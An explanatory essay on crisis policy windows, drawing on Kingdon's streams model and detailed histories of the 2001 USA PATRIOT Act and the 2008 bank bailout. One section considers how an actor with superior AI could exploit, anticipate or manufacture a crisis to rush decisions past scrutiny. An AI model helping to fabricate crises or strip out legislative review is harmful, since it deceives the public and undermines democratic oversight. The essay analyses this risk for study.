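# Crisis policy windows: political decisions made in days or weeks, and what an AI lead could do with them

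## How a crisis shortens political decisions

A crisis policy window is a short period after a shock, such as a terrorist attack or a bank failure, in which a government can make a major decision that it could not make before. Its most visible feature is speed. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the surveillance powers of US police and intelligence agencies, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 2008 bank bailout became law about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, even though the House of Representatives voted down an earlier version. Decision time is the time from the triggering event to a binding decision, such as a signed law or an order in force.

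Major US laws usually take much longer. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, took 187 days from introduction to signature, even though one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress (Hughes and Carlson, 2015, *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*). Hughes and Carlson analysed more than 2,200 important bills from 1949 to 2010 and found that divided government adds about 60 days on average, but only when the parties are fairly far apart. Their full study, *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process* (2015), counts from the day a member introduces the bill and leaves out the months or years of argument and drafting beforehand. The true gap between ordinary and crisis lawmaking is therefore wider than these figures suggest.

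Congress also has a fast track for budget bills, called reconciliation, which limits Senate debate to 20 hours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2016), the 24 reconciliation bills that reached a president between 1980 and early 2016 still took an average of 155 days after Congress adopted the budget plan that called for them. The quickest took 27 days and the slowest 384. Limits on debate therefore cannot fully explain how a law passes in two weeks.

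### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known explanation comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how topics reached federal health and transportation policymakers in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he borrowed from an older theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as they look for solutions to their problems. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently of one another.

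The problem stream consists of conditions that people want the government to address. Officials notice a condition when statistics worsen, an existing programme draws complaints, or something terrible happens. The policy stream consists of proposals. In a passage reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon describes researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts trying out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and in draft bills, a "softening up" that often takes years. The politics stream covers elections, party control, organised interests and the national mood, meaning what officials believe the public wants.

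A window opens when people in power are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have both a motive and a chance to adopt it, all at the same time. Someone usually has to connect these, and Kingdon calls that person a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs spend time, money and reputation on attaching a favoured proposal to whatever problem has just become urgent. The proposal may be much older than the problem, and its sponsor may first have wanted it for another reason, such as a bigger budget for an agency.

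Policymakers shift their attention faster than anyone can draft a proposal, and for crises this mismatch matters more than anything else in the model. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that policymakers often turn to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch, and that most windows close unused. A plan or legal text written before the crisis is therefore valuable, because someone can bring it out when the window opens. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm goes further, arguing that earlier drafts and the relationships behind them determine almost all of the content of crisis legislation. This is an advocate's generalisation from three American examples, one of which also shows the limits of a ready text. A federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack of US government networks came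 to light in 2020. Congress drew heavily on them for a law on reporting cyber incidents, but did not pass it until 2022.

Kingdon set out to explain how a topic gets onto the agenda, rather than how it becomes law. Later scholars therefore split the policy window in two, as Signé (2026) recounts in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. In the agenda window, a problem is paired with a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal's backers have to get it past party leaders and anyone else who can block it. The two windows can be years apart in ordinary times, but a crisis can open both within the same fortnight, so legislators vote on a remedy while they are still working out what went wrong.

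Political scientists use Kingdon's model constantly, but DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that many of them define its terms loosely or not at all. They collected 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite the framework, and only 334 of the abstracts stated that the article applied it. Success stories may also make the model look better than it is. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, a study of the Obama administration's turn toward Myanmar in 2009, argues that windows vary in size and are harder to use than the famous examples imply. Kingdon's streams are a good guide to what to look for after a shock, especially where the text came from, but they do not predict which shocks will produce a law.

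### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes one problem to the top of the political agenda. The term is Kingdon's, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes his full definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm or reveal possible future harm to a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. This last condition explains some of the pressure for speed, because officials have no time to prepare a response privately before voters demand one.

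Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much effect one will have. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Focusing events lead to new laws much less reliably. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because organised groups on each side fill the debate with rival accounts of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues list several factors that add to an event's effect: its suddenness, its severity, how people frame its cause, and the agencies and laws already in place.

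By this definition the COVID-19 pandemic was not a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over months, and it struck everywhere. Yet DeLeo and colleagues found that it had a profound effect on what Congress and the US press discussed. Bad statistics that pile up quickly enough, as they did in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, can open a window much as an explosion or an earthquake does, even without a single dramatic day.

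### What haste removes

A bill in Congress normally goes to a committee first. The committee may hold a hearing, which Emory Libraries' *Legislative history process* describes as a chance for members and the public to learn the bill's strengths and weaknesses. Members then revise the text in a session called a markup, and the full chamber debates it and votes on amendments. The US Constitution requires neither a hearing nor a markup. Leaders in a hurry can take a bill straight to the floor, and both chambers can set aside the rules that give members time to read it.

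Each omission removes a different protection:

- Without hearings, the committee members and staff who know the subject best do not test the text in public.
- Without reading time, members vote on a summary from their leaders.
- Without amendments, an opponent can only threaten to vote no, since there is no way to propose a repair.
- Without outside comment, the companies, state officials and civil liberties groups who would have to live with the law cannot point out its mistakes.
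- Without an impact estimate, nobody has an independent figure for the cost. In a crisis that figure may be guesswork anyway, because the cost depends on how bad things get.

These losses fall least on whoever wrote the draft, who already knows what is in it while everyone else is catching up. Some people also create this imbalance on purpose. Signé summarises research by Johannesson and Qvist on advocates who shape the decision process by keeping opponents out of the room, steering scrutiny away from the controversial parts, or presenting a large change in small steps so that decision-makers commit to each before they see the whole. These tactics work best when the process is temporary or exceptional, and a crisis process is usually both.

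Even in a crisis, the House and Senate must each pass a bill by majority vote, in identical wording. The president then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*. A group whose votes the leaders need can therefore still win changes to the bill within days.

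A decision also needs someone to carry it out. In a 2026 study of how governments might respond to an AI crisis, the London think tank Chatham House found that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and procedures but rarely create new ones from nothing. The study drew on interviews and on the responses to the 2008 financial crash, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. Central banks and finance ministries could act in 2008 because they already had staff, money and expertise. The World Health Organization had no means of enforcement in 2020, and the urgency of the pandemic did not give it any. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but a new power clearly does little in its first week if no agency can exercise it.

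### Two fast routes, and what remains afterward

A government in a hurry can pass a new law or use a standing emergency power. An earlier law or constitution already grants this power, so the executive can use it at once, without a new vote. Often the executive must first formally declare a state of emergency, which temporarily gives the government extra powers.

When a crisis response needs a new law, the legislature votes after the shock. Whoever has a draft ready still needs a majority, so opponents can bargain over their votes. When the executive uses a standing power instead, the legislature voted on it years earlier, perhaps with a quite different emergency in mind. The executive alone decides that the conditions now hold, which can cut the decision time to hours. Opponents can challenge the decision afterward, in court or through a vote to end the emergency. According to Chatham House,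 concentrated authority produces fast decisions where others accept it as legitimate, but the response tends to stall where they contest it. A law passed in one crisis may also give the executive a standing power for the next.

Legislators who dislike a hurried law but feel unable to vote against it often ask for a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to build a majority for renewal, at a time when the fear may have faded, instead of critics having to build one for repeal. The clause offers little protection against a bad law if renewal becomes routine.

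The worry behind such clauses is the ratchet effect, in which powers gained in a crisis shrink afterward but not to their old level. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that hasty changes become entrenched, sometimes for decades, and that "temporary" measures have permanently enlarged the US government. Mercatus, a research centre that favours free markets and limited government, offers this as an interpretation of American history. To check whether a particular power followed this pattern, one can compare what the government could do before the crisis, at its height and some years later.

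### Exploiting, anticipating and manufacturing a window

In a crisis, finished drafts are scarce, and so are people who can read a rival's draft overnight, estimate its effects and guess which legislators will give way. AI systems can do some of this work. An AI-advantaged actor is a government, company or small group with access to much more capable AI than its rivals or overseers have. If every legislator's office had equally good AI, all sides would read and draft faster and nobody would gain an advantage.

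Even without a lead in AI, large technology companies are unusual in Kingdon's scheme because a single firm can work in all three streams at once. Signé reports the view of Khanal and colleagues that these firms have become "super policy entrepreneurs". They can draw attention to one problem over another, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research.

An actor with an advantage could use it in three ways, which require different abilities. It could exploit a window by drafting, persuading and counting votes faster or better than others once a crisis it did not cause has begun. It could anticipate a window by judging what kind of shock is likely and preparing the text, allies and arguments in advance. It could also manufacture a window by deliberately causing, provoking or fabricating a crisis to justify a decision.

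Exploiting or anticipating a crisis is ordinary politics. Chatham House recommends this kind of preparation to governments, and gabsherm to campaigners who worry about AI. Manufacturing a crisis is a deception or an attack, and it carries a risk of exposure that preparation does not. In an article on how to improve Kingdon's account, Cairney contrasts policy entrepreneurs who wait for an opportunity, like surfers waiting for a wave, with those who create one, like Poseidon moving the sea. Most successful policy entrepreneurs have been surfers. An official who knowingly exaggerates a real incident falls between exploiting a crisis and manufacturing one, because the incident is real but part of the emergency is invented.

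Past crises give some idea of how much room each of these strategies would have, provided one asks the same questions about every case. How long after the triggering event was the decision made? Who held the draft when the policy window opened? What did opponents change before the decision became binding? Did the powers expire, shrink, or stay in force after the emergency ended?

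## The USA PATRIOT Act: 45 days in 2001

On September 12, 2001, Viet Dinh, an assistant attorney general, gathered half a dozen lawyers and policy advisers at the US Justice Department and asked them what was wrong with the country's anti-terrorism laws. Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted every power that law enforcement needed and the Constitution allowed. The group spent several days listing complaints, some of which had circulated in the FBI and the department for years, as the journalist Robert O'Harrow recounts in *No Place to Hide*. Dinh slept on an office couch while his staff turned the list into a 40-page bill.

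Before members of Congress had a text to read, Ashcroft publicly called on them to pass the plan within a week. He delivered the text on Wednesday, September 19. The administration wanted it passed by that Friday, according to *Statement Of U.S. Senator Russ Feingold On The Anti-Terrorism Bill* (Feingold, 2001).

Ashcroft lost some goodwill on his own side by rushing. Other departments normally review a bill before it goes to Congress, but none saw this one before September 17, according to Wong's *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (2005), which draws on the journalist Steven Brill. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, learned of the package when Ashcroft announced it on television.

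### Old proposals in a new bill

Dinh's team could write quickly because Congress had already argued over much of the material. Three examples show how far back it went:

- **Tracing email.** Police could already get a court order to record which numbers a telephone dialled, on much weaker grounds than a wiretap requires. The FBI had sought to extend this power to email during the Clinton administration. Senators revived the idea on September 13 in an amendment to a spending bill, which they received half an hour before the debate and passed after about 30 minutes. Section 216 of the PATRIOT Act made a similar change.
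- **Roving wiretaps.** These orders follow a person from phone to phone, instead of covering a single line. Wong lists them among the "off the shelf" items that the Justice Department took from the anti-terrorism proposals of 1996.
- **Domestic terrorism.** In 1995 Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed a definition of domestic terrorism and emergency wiretaps for terrorism cases. Republicans led the vote to kill the amendment, and Ashcroft, then a senator, voted with them. The 2001 bill contained a very similar definition, as Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001).

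The record indicates that before the attacks the government had a stock of old proposals and a list of grievances, and that its lawyers needed about a week to turn them into a bill. It does not support the later claim by some critics that the whole act had already been written.

Not all of the old proposals passed. The Justice Department had wanted for years to freeze a defendant's assets before conviction, even if they had no connection to the alleged crime, and Congress refused again. Like the administration, Leahy used the window for unfinished business. He added large parts of a crime victims bill he had been promoting before the attacks, including a measure he had been forced to drop the previous year.

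### From the deadline to the signature

Leahy brought his own 165-page draft to the September 19 meeting, so Ashcroft could not present his as the only plan available. The two drafts agreed on email tracing, money laundering and easier wiretaps in spying cases, but Ashcroft's went much further on detention and on sharing information between agencies.

More than 150 organisations, from civil rights groups to gun owners, signed a public appeal for calm deliberation. O'Harrow found that several key officials had still not heard of the appeal a year later. A letter of September 21, drafted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had more effect. Bob Barr, a conservative Republican, signed it with four other members of the House Judiciary Committee. It listed ten provisions that needed more debate. Three days later, all the committee's Democrats and a few Republicans objected to the timetable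 at a hearing, and Sensenbrenner postponed the committee's work on the bill by a week.

He used the time to negotiate with John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the committee. On October 3 the committee approved their version by 36 votes to 0, after more than six hours of debate, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2001). Under their version, many of the new surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2003.

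In the Senate, Leahy instead negotiated directly with the White House to save time, and by October 1 he believed he had a deal. Ashcroft withdrew from it the next morning. Timothy Flanigan, the White House lawyer who had made the concessions, later described the withdrawal as normal in a fast negotiation. Leahy felt betrayed, but he introduced a bill on October 4 that gave the Justice Department much more than he had intended. Senate leaders sent it to the floor without a committee markup.

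On October 9 Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, asked the Senate to pass the bill without debate or amendments. A single objection can block such a request, and Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, objected. He told the Associated Press that he did not understand why senators could not have a few hours of debate (Holland, 2001, *Senator Blocks Attempt to Pass Bill*). The Senate gave him about four hours on October 11, rejected his three amendments and passed the bill 96 to 1.

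Daschle and Leahy told Feingold that if he opened the bill to changes, other senators would add still broader powers. They did not tell him that his amendments were wrong, and Leahy agreed with nearly all of them. Once leaders have reached a deal under pressure, even members who dislike it have a reason to oppose reopening it.

House leaders then replaced the bill that their committee had approved unanimously. According to the ACLU, they substituted a text close to the Senate's in the early hours of October 12. The House passed it that day by 337 to 79. On October 15 Daschle's staff opened a letter containing anthrax. With parts of the Capitol closed, a small group of leaders and officials settled the differences between the two bills in private. Sensenbrenner introduced the resulting bill on October 23. The House passed it on October 24 by 357 to 66, the Senate followed on October 25 by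 98 to 1, and President Bush signed it on October 26.

### How long members had the final text

Nobody has established exactly when members received the final text. The Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* concludes that the public had no access to it before the vote, and that members had almost none. The House debated the bill on the evening of its introduction, under a procedure that allows no amendments. Conyers complained that his side had only two copies. Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, said nobody had really had a chance to look at it, because members had been out of their offices. The House voted the next day, so its members had about one night with the text, and senators had two days at most.

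Sensenbrenner answered that the bill held no surprises, because everything in it had appeared either in the bill of October 12 or in separate legislation on money laundering (Congressional Record, 2001). He was largely right about the powers. But the negotiators had removed two of them, including email tracing in criminal cases, from the list of powers that would expire, as Leahy told the Senate. A member who relied on the earlier version would have missed the change.

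The Nation later wrote that almost no one had time to read the 342-page bill. This is plausible, though nobody counted how many members did. Ashcroft appeared before Leahy's committee for an hour and 45 minutes on September 25 and promised prompt replies to written questions, but none arrived before the final vote.

### Secret searches, business records and national security letters

Three sections drew much of the later criticism.

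Section 213 allowed federal agents with a warrant to search a home or office secretly and tell the owner afterward. A judge had to find reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice might cause harm, such as endangering the investigation. Feingold objected that an owner who does not know about a search cannot point out that the police have the wrong house. The section covered every federal crime, and agents came to use it mostly in drug cases. In the year to September 2013, the federal courts reported 11,129 requests for such warrants or for extensions of the delay, and only 51 concerned terrorism.

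Section 215 expanded the FBI's access to business records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) had set up a secret court to approve the surveillance of spies and other agents of foreign powers. Before 2001 the FBI could ask this court for the records of such suspects, but only from a few kinds of business, such as hotels, car rental firms and storage companies. Under section 215 the FBI could demand "any tangible things" from anyone, including libraries and hospitals, and the records no longer had to belong to a suspect. Whoever received an order could not reveal it.

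Section 505 loosened the rules for national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand telephone, internet, bank or credit records without a judge's approval. Before the Act, the FBI needed specific facts linking the person to a foreign power. Section 505 required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying, and it let the head of a local field office sign the letter. The Justice Department's inspector general later counted about 8,500 requests in 2000 and more than 39,000 in 2003. The letters also came with a gag order. The Washington Post's *The FBI's Secret Scrutiny* reported that one recipient, a Connecticut library organisation, had to sue for the right to object in public.

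### What opponents won

The final law was narrower than Ashcroft's draft in several ways. The comparison below draws on O'Harrow, Feingold, Wong and Leahy's speech, and on PBS NewsHour's *Senate Approves Aviation Security, Anti-Terrorism Bills* (2001) for the limit on detention.

| Subject | Administration's draft, September 19 | Final law, October 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Noncitizens suspected of terrorism | Indefinite detention | Seven days before charges or deportation proceedings, with reviews every six months if detention continued |
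| Evidence from foreign wiretaps that would be illegal in the US | Usable against US citizens in court | Dropped |
| Freezing unrelated assets before conviction | Allowed | Dropped |
| Student records | No court order | Court order required |
| Grand jury information passed to intelligence agencies | No role for a court | Notice to a court afterward |
| Use of FISA surveillance | Foreign intelligence is "a" purpose | Foreign intelligence is "a significant" purpose |
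| Expiry date | None | End of 2005 for many of the surveillance powers |

Some of these gains were smaller in practice than on paper. The government hardly needed the new detention power, because it was already jailing hundreds of people for immigration violations under older laws.

The sunset clauses, which lasted longest, were sponsored mainly by Dick Armey, the House majority leader and one of the most conservative members of Congress. Leahy wanted them too but lacked the votes in the Senate. The House committee had chosen a sunset after two years, the full House had chosen five years, and the Senate had chosen no sunset. When the leaders met on October 17, a Bush administration envoy demanded that they remove the sunsets. Leahy said on a WNYC Studios programme that Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, told the envoy to shut up or get out. The leaders settled on four years.

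Sections 213 and 505 had no sunset, so of the three powers described above, only the one over business records would come up for renewal.

### The case for speed, and Feingold's objection

Supporters of a quick vote had a serious argument that delay was dangerous. Ashcroft believed that associates of the hijackers might still be in the country, and he told Congress that each day under the old statutes gave terrorists an advantage. Sensenbrenner opposed a formal conference between the two chambers because it would delay powers that the police urgently needed. Even Leahy, who resented the pressure, told the Senate that Americans deserved fast work.

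Defenders also argued that many of the powers were ordinary. In the act's defence, the Justice Department's *Preserving Life & Liberty* quotes Joe Biden, then a senator, who said it was "crazy" that the FBI could get a wiretap to investigate the mafia but not terrorists.

Before the September 11 attacks, a set of rules known as "the wall" separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. The Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts* describes FBI agents who learned shortly before the attacks that an al-Qaeda terrorist had entered the United States, but whose colleagues told them they were not allowed to act on the information. The PATRIOT Act loosened these rules by requiring only that foreign intelligence be a significant purpose of FISA surveillance, rather than the primary one.

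The 9/11 Commission later found that the officials in this case had misunderstood the rules, and that the agents could have searched for the man under existing law. Clearer guidance might have solved part of the problem. The case is a reason to let intelligence officers talk to detectives, but it has no bearing on other parts of the bill, such as secret searches in drug cases.

Feingold supported much of this, including search warrants for voicemail, updated offences for biological weapons and longer time limits for prosecuting terrorists. Like everyone else, he accepted Congress rushing aid to the stricken cities, but he objected to passing permanent changes to police powers at the same speed, especially because many of them applied to crimes unrelated to terrorism. He conceded that a police state would catch more terrorists, but said it would not be America.

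His most specific objection was to section 215, which he warned would let the government collect information on virtually anyone merely by saying that it wanted the records for a terrorism or espionage investigation. At the time, this could be taken as a description of the worst case.

### What happened to the powers

Congress could not agree on a renewal before the end of 2005, so it passed two short extensions. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. It renewed three powers for only four more years: section 215, roving wiretaps in intelligence cases, and a power added in 2004 to monitor suspected foreign terrorists who had no known link to a group. The renewal also tightened some rules, such as by normally requiring agents to reveal a secret search within 30 days.

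The sunset forced Congress to vote on the powers again but did not require the government to explain how it had used them, and members had little evidence to judge them by. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes a debate in "virtually complete darkness", because the administration insisted on keeping every power but gave almost no details of their use.

The most important use of section 215 began two months later, in May 2006, when the FISA court secretly approved the bulk collection of American telephone records. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been collecting them since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. When the court approved this, the law required records to be relevant to an investigation. The government argued that it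 could find terrorists' contacts only by searching the whole collection, and that the whole collection was therefore relevant.

Congress renewed section 215 again in 2010 and 2011, while this interpretation was still secret. Senator Ron Wyden, who had learned of it through the Intelligence Committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to discover how the government read the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. In June 2013 newspapers revealed the programme, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. A federal oversight board reported the next year that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

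On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection. The three temporary powers were due to expire on June 1. Congress let them lapse for a day and then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Under the act, telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to ask for those connected to a specific person, account or device. The act also renewed the three powers until December 2019, and Congress later extended them to March 2020.

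They then expired, almost by accident. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills in the spring of 2020, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders cancelled the final vote. Congress has not restored them.

Only some of the PATRIOT Act's powers expired in March 2020. EPIC's *PATRIOT Act*, a summary by a privacy group, states that the act itself expired then, but adds that agencies kept most of their authority. Secret searches, national security letters, email tracing and the lower barrier between intelligence and criminal work remain. The FBI can still use the expired powers in investigations that began before the lapse.

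The ratchet effect fits most of this history, but not section 215. For new investigations, the FBI's power to demand business records under FISA has gone back to roughly the short list of businesses it covered before the attacks. The reversal took more than 18 years and required a leak, a court ruling and a failed renewal. Those events would not have ended the expanded power without the expiry date that Armey and Leahy obtained in 2001.

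### The war authorization of September 14

Congress made a larger decision with even less debate when it passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on September 14, three days after the attacks. The vote was 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House, where Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against it. Bush signed it on September 18.

Its central provision, a single sentence, lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. It names no enemy or country and has no end date.

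Members of Congress narrowed the military force authorization before the vote. The White House had first asked for authority to prevent any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, but congressional leaders insisted on a link to September 11. Later administrations interpreted that link broadly, applying the law to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and, from 2014, to Islamic State, in countries including Yemen, Somalia, Libya and Syria. The Bush administration also cited the authorization as a legal basis for wiretapping without FISA orders, a power that Congress had not granted in the PATRIOT Act.

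Lee spent years trying to repeal the authorization. A House committee adopted her proposal in 2017, but Republican leaders removed it before the full House could vote on it. In December 2025 Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq but left the 2001 authorization in force.

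## The 2008 bank bailout: two weeks and a failed vote

The plan for the 2008 bank bailout began as a memo that spring. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend in mid-March, and US Treasury officials concluded that they should prepare for worse. *The Financial Crisis* (2009) is an inside account of what followed by Phillip Swagel, who was then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy. He wrote the memo with Neel Kashkari, another adviser to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they called it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", after the glass that covers a fire alarm. In April they and Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

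Banks held large amounts of securities built from bundles of home loans, which were losing value as borrowers defaulted. Such losses eat into a bank's capital, the cushion between what it owns and what it owes. A bank with too little capital cuts back its lending and may fail. The memo went through more than a dozen drafts and listed four ways for the government to help:

- buy the bad securities from the banks
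- insure the securities against further losses
- buy shares in the banks, which adds capital directly
- refinance risky home loans into government-guaranteed ones on a huge scale, so that the securities built on them would recover

The officials expected US financial institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and they envisaged a government fund of $500 billion.

Every option needed a new law, and nobody at the Treasury thought Congress would pass one. The economy was still growing, and the government was about to send out tax rebates. Swagel calls it "unimaginable" that Congress would have given a Treasury secretary such a fund that spring. Paulson and Bernanke could ask for it only by telling Congress that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and he adds that by then it could well be too late. Three other Treasury officials, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018),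 recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* a further worry that if the Treasury asked for emergency powers and Congress refused, the refusal might cause the collapse that the officials feared.

They therefore kept the memo in reserve for five months. An actor with an AI lead would draft much faster, but that speed could not have helped them in April, because there was not yet a crisis that Congress could see.

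### Was the bill already written?

The evidence suggests that the Treasury had not written the bailout bill months earlier, although critics often claim it had. Their claim originates with Tony Fratto, a White House spokesman. He told reporters in September 2008 that officials had drawn up the plan as a contingency over the previous weeks and months, which is true of the memo.

Lee's *Economic/Mortgage Crisis Bailout* (2008) reproduces the three-page draft in full. The draft covers only mortgages and related securities issued on or before September 17, 2008, two days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. It would also have raised the legal limit on the national debt to $11.315 trillion. Congress had set the limit at $10.615 trillion in a housing law of July 30, so the Treasury's lawyers added $700 billion to a figure that had not existed in April. The fund was $200 billion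 larger than the one in the memo.

These details cannot rule out that someone put new dates and sums into an older draft, but no such draft has surfaced, and accounts of that week describe improvisation. Swagel recalls Treasury and Federal Reserve staff working late into the night of September 17 to assemble options, which he found familiar from the spring. The Los Angeles Times' *Suddenly, those bailout buckets looked too small* describes a conference call in which Bernanke insisted that the government buy troubled mortgage debt. Paulson and his staff then fleshed out the plan before walking to the White House for a 3:30 p.m. meeting.

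The Treasury most likely prepared the options in a memo months ahead and wrote the bill in a few days. The PATRIOT Act also began as old material rather than a finished text. The memo saved the officials some analysis but did not settle which option was best, and Paulson abandoned the one he chose in September within a month.

### September 15 to October 3

Lehman's bankruptcy frightened investors in money market funds, which many people considered as safe as a bank account. One large fund held Lehman debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors pulled a net $200 billion out of such funds between September 5 and 19, more than 7% of the total. The funds had been major buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to cover costs such as wages. Companies began calling the Treasury to say they might not make payroll.

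| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, September 15 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| Tuesday, September 16 | The Federal Reserve rescues the insurer AIG with an emergency loan |
| Thursday, September 18 | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for authority to buy bad assets |
| Saturday, September 20 | The Treasury sends Congress its three-page text |
| September 23 and 24 | Paulson and Bernanke testify in public |
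| Saturday, September 27 | Negotiators reach a deal late in the evening |
| Monday, September 29 | The House rejects the bill, 228 to 205 |
| Wednesday, October 1 | The Senate passes a larger bill, 74 to 25 |
| Friday, October 3 | The House passes the Senate's bill, 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it |

The decision time was 18 days from Lehman's bankruptcy, or 15 from the request to congressional leaders.

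The government used existing powers where it had them. On September 19 the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, drawing on an emergency fund that Congress had created in 1934 to steady the dollar. But Paulson told his staff that a step as large as rescuing the banks needed the explicit endorsement of Congress. He ruled out looking for a loophole, such as reinterpreting the July housing law to use $300 billion that remained unspent.

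The draft he sent still gave him unusual freedom. It would have let the Treasury secretary buy mortgage-related assets from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms he chose. The $700 billion limit applied to the amount outstanding at any one time, so he could have sold assets and spent the money again. He would have had to report to Congress after three months and then twice a year. Section 8 would have barred any court or administrative agency from reviewing his decisions.

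Jane Harman, a California Democrat who eventually voted for the rescue, summed up the draft as "Dear Congress, please send a $700 billion blank check, love, Hank" (Congressional Record, 2008). Swagel insists that the Treasury meant the text as a starting point, not a demand, but he concedes that sending something so sparse was a mistake.

Members again had little time with the final wording. Doc Hastings, a Republican from Washington state, complained in his *Statement from Hastings on his Vote Against the $700 Billion Bailout* (2008) that the text became public only on Sunday, the night before the vote. House rules normally require a two-thirds majority to take up the terms of a debate on the day the Rules Committee reports them. *Waiving Requirement of Clause 6(a) of Rule XIII* (2008), in the Congressional Record, reprints the resolution that House leaders brought up that Sunday to suspend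 this requirement for two days. The leaders also put the bailout into an existing bill on tax relief for soldiers, volunteer firefighters and Peace Corps volunteers. Both chambers had already passed versions of that bill, so the new text did not have to go through a committee.

The House rejected the deal even though the leaders of both parties supported it. Democrats voted 140 to 95 for it and Republicans 133 to 65 against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 674*. An election was five weeks away, and voters had been calling their representatives to protest.

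The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 8.8% that day. Jester and colleagues put the loss at more than $1 trillion, on the market's worst day since the crash of October 1987. The failed vote was probably the main cause but not the only one. PBS NewsHour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008) notes that prices were plunging before the chair announced the result, and several European governments were rescuing banks the same day.

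Two days later the Senate put the bailout into a different House bill, originally about insurance cover for mental illness. The Senate voted at 9:22 p.m., according to its *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008). Senators added tax relief and incentives for renewable energy, and raised federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per account. When the House voted again, the bill gained a net 32 Democrats and 26 Republicans, based on the totals in ProPublica's *House Vote 681*, though most Republicans still voted no.

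Hastings was one of them, and he explained that the bailout provisions had not changed since Monday. He was essentially right. The rejected bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2008), already had sections on court review, purchases in stages, executive pay and a special inspector general, under the same headings and numbers as the final law. The House rebellion led to tax breaks and a bigger guarantee for savers, but hardly any further limits on the Treasury. Negotiators had won the limits already in the bill during the week before the first vote, when the leaders were still collecting votes and the text could be changed.

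The market fall may have changed votes, but it was poor evidence that the bill would calm investors. The Dow Jones index dropped 18% in the week after Bush signed it. To get the money, officials had told Congress, first in private and then on television, that the financial world seemed to be ending. Swagel thinks this must have contributed to the sudden halt in spending by families and firms that autumn, though he cannot say how much. He also doubts that smaller measures would have prevented the halt.

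### What Congress added

The law, whose official name is the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. It differed from the Treasury's draft in these main ways:

- The Treasury got the money in stages. It could spend $250 billion at once and another $100 billion when the president certified the need. For the last $350 billion, the president had to send Congress a written plan.
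- Courts could review the secretary's decisions and overturn arbitrary or unlawful ones. They still could not order him to stop most purchases, except to remedy a violation of the Constitution.
- Congress created a special inspector general with powers of investigation and a five-member Congressional Oversight Panel, and it told its own auditors to monitor the spending. Treasury staff joked that more people would work on overseeing TARP than on TARP.
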